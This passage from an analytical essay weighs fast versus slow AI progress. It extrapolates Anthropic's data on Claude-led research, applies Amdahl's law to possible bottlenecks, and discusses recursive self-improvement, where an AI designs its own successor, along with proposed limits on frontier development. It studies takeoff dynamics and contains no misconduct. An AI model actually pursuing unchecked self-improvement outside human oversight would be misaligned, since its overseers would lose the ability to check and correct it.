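Estimates of how much faster people would have to work to double overall progress therefore vary a lot. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast, and suggests that the AI Futures Project's model would give about eight times. Cotra's estimate was about ten times. Anthropic had claimed that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, which Redwood Research interprets as people working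 about 40 times as fast.

Amdahl's law shows how a small disagreement about labour's share of the time needed to make progress could produce estimates this far apart. If the share is 63%, labour has to become five times as fast to double the pace of progress. If it is 51.3%, labour has to become about 40 times as fast, and at 50% no increase in speed is enough. The estimates come from more detailed reasoning, but they are probably also sensitive to small differences in assumptions. Forecasters would need to know very precisely how much progress depends on computing power, and AI companies keep most of the relevant data secret.

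### Extrapolating from two numbers

Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. There are at least two simple ways to extrapolate from this rise if we take the February figure as 1%.

Assuming linear growth, the share rises by 25 percentage points every six months, or about 4.2 a month. At that rate, it would rise the remaining 24 points to reach half in just under six months, in February 2027.

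On a logistic curve, the odds double at regular intervals, as in the estimate of how fast Claude Code spread. The odds rose about 35-fold, from 1:99 in February to 26:74 in August. That is a little over five doublings in six months, or one about every five weeks. Another one and a half doublings would bring the odds to even in October 2026.

A logistic curve can level off below 100%. If current methods can't do some of the work, the share might level off at 60% or 40%. All four curves in this table pass through the same two points.

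| Curve | Claude leads half | Claude leads 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | February 2027 | November 2027 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 100% | October 2026 | January 2027 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 60% | November 2026 | Never |
| Logistic, levelling off at 40% | Never | Never |

Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right. The February figure is also only an upper limit. If the true share was 0.5%, the logistic curve that levels off at 100% would reach 50% in late September instead of October.

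Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, notes that this agrees with other forecasting methods. Todd's forecast is close to the straight line, which gives 68% in June 2027 and 95% at the end of December. The logistic curve that levels off at 100% already reaches 99% in June.

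Anthropic's published series stops in August, before the month when that curve crosses half. In October, METR staff found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model. This is some evidence against Claude leading half of the research by then, although Claude might have led the less important half.

The tasks that Claude took over first were presumably the easiest for it, so the remaining 74% of the work may be automated more slowly. Owen's interviewees would expect this, since they thought coding would be automated early and choosing research directions late. But Claude is also improving, and each new model may be able to do tasks that the previous one couldn't. Growth in Claude's share could speed up or slow down depending on which effect is larger, and we can't tell which from the two data points.

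Longer series can change pace too. Time horizons began to double faster, and *METR Time Horizons* expects their growth to slow again.

Companies may also decide to slow down, which no one can predict from a trend curve. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company's figures would probably shift if AI developers coordinated on their pace. Some developers are discussing how to do that. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree on common limits for their models and not cross one until they have reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

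Pachocki's proposed limits use several measurements, including how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this measurement leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay below a limit based only on text prediction while its agents kept getting better at programming and research.

### The case for slow change

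*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that AI will change the world slowly. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products and change how they work. Even if invention is fast, the later stages can take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors for about 40 years, until their owners had reorganised the buildings and the work around the motors. People also have good reason to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

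This argument applies well to much of science. A drug company with a perfect agent for designing clinical trials would still have to recruit patients, wait to see whether they got better, and persuade a regulator to approve the drug and doctors to prescribe it.

Coding agents only partly fit this view. They spread much faster than electric motors did, but many developers already used the code editors and command lines the agents ran in, so they had little to reorganise. Companies got more code after adopting agents, but Chen and Stratton found no clear rise in finished work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts such a gap between using a tool and benefiting from it. The gap might close as companies change how they review and plan work, but it is too early to know whether that will take two years or twenty.

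Outside software, progress so far looks broad and gradual. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes good at a small set of tasks, from "rising tides", in which it improves more steadily at many. They asked workers to evaluate AI on over 3,000 tasks from the workers' own occupations, collected more than 17,000 evaluations, and found little evidence of crashing waves. If that continues, people in other fields should get some warning before AI can do their work. However, the study included only tasks that involve text, which are the ones a language model can attempt, and it can't show what would happen if AI research itself sped up.

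### The case for a fast takeoff

AI research may be the most important exception to slow diffusion. The people who build the agents also use them, so nobody has to persuade a customer, and a company can switch all its staff to a new model within days. The experiments run on computers, and many produce a score. If agents speed up this research, the next agents will be better and can speed it up further.

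Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that this trend, if it continues far enough and with enough computing power, leads to a system that can design and develop its own successor. The company calls this recursive self-improvement and adds that it is not inevitable. In the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, as The Decoder describes it, only computing power limits the pace.

Whether such a loop speeds up or fades depends on whether better AI makes research faster more quickly than the remaining ideas get harder to find. A small difference has a huge effect. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes a year, and compare how long ten doublings take:

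| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 30% less time than the one before | 3.2 years |
| The same time | 10 years |
| 30% more time than the one before | 43 years |

The acceleration observed at Anthropic is some evidence for the first row. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR also observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That finding would be very informative, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

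A bottleneck can also stay hidden until progress is much faster. Suppose AI can speed up 90% of the work of improving a model and can't affect the other 10%. By Amdahl's law, making the 90% 2.25 times as fast doubles the overall pace, so the other 10% would hardly be noticeable as an obstacle. A fivefold overall speed-up requires making the 90% nine times as fast, and a tenfold one is impossible however fast that part becomes. So the doubling at Anthropic is fairly weak evidence about whether a tenfold acceleration is possible.

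People who expect a fast takeoff can reply that AI would also speed up the remaining 10%, for example by finding ways to learn as much from smaller experiments. That is plausible, since making training more efficient is research with a clear metric to improve, which AI should be good at. But results from small experiments don't always hold for large models, and some of the remaining work may be people deciding whether to trust the results. If agents produce most of the research, a company that skips this step could build its next model on mistakes that its tests don't detect.

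Narayanan and Kapoor could also be right about the wider world even if AI research speeds up sharply. A company might improve its models several times as fast as before while hospitals, regulators and universities change at their usual pace. Much better models would put more pressure on those institutions to adapt, and might help them do it, but wouldn't shorten studies that have to follow people for years, such as a five-year study of a diet.
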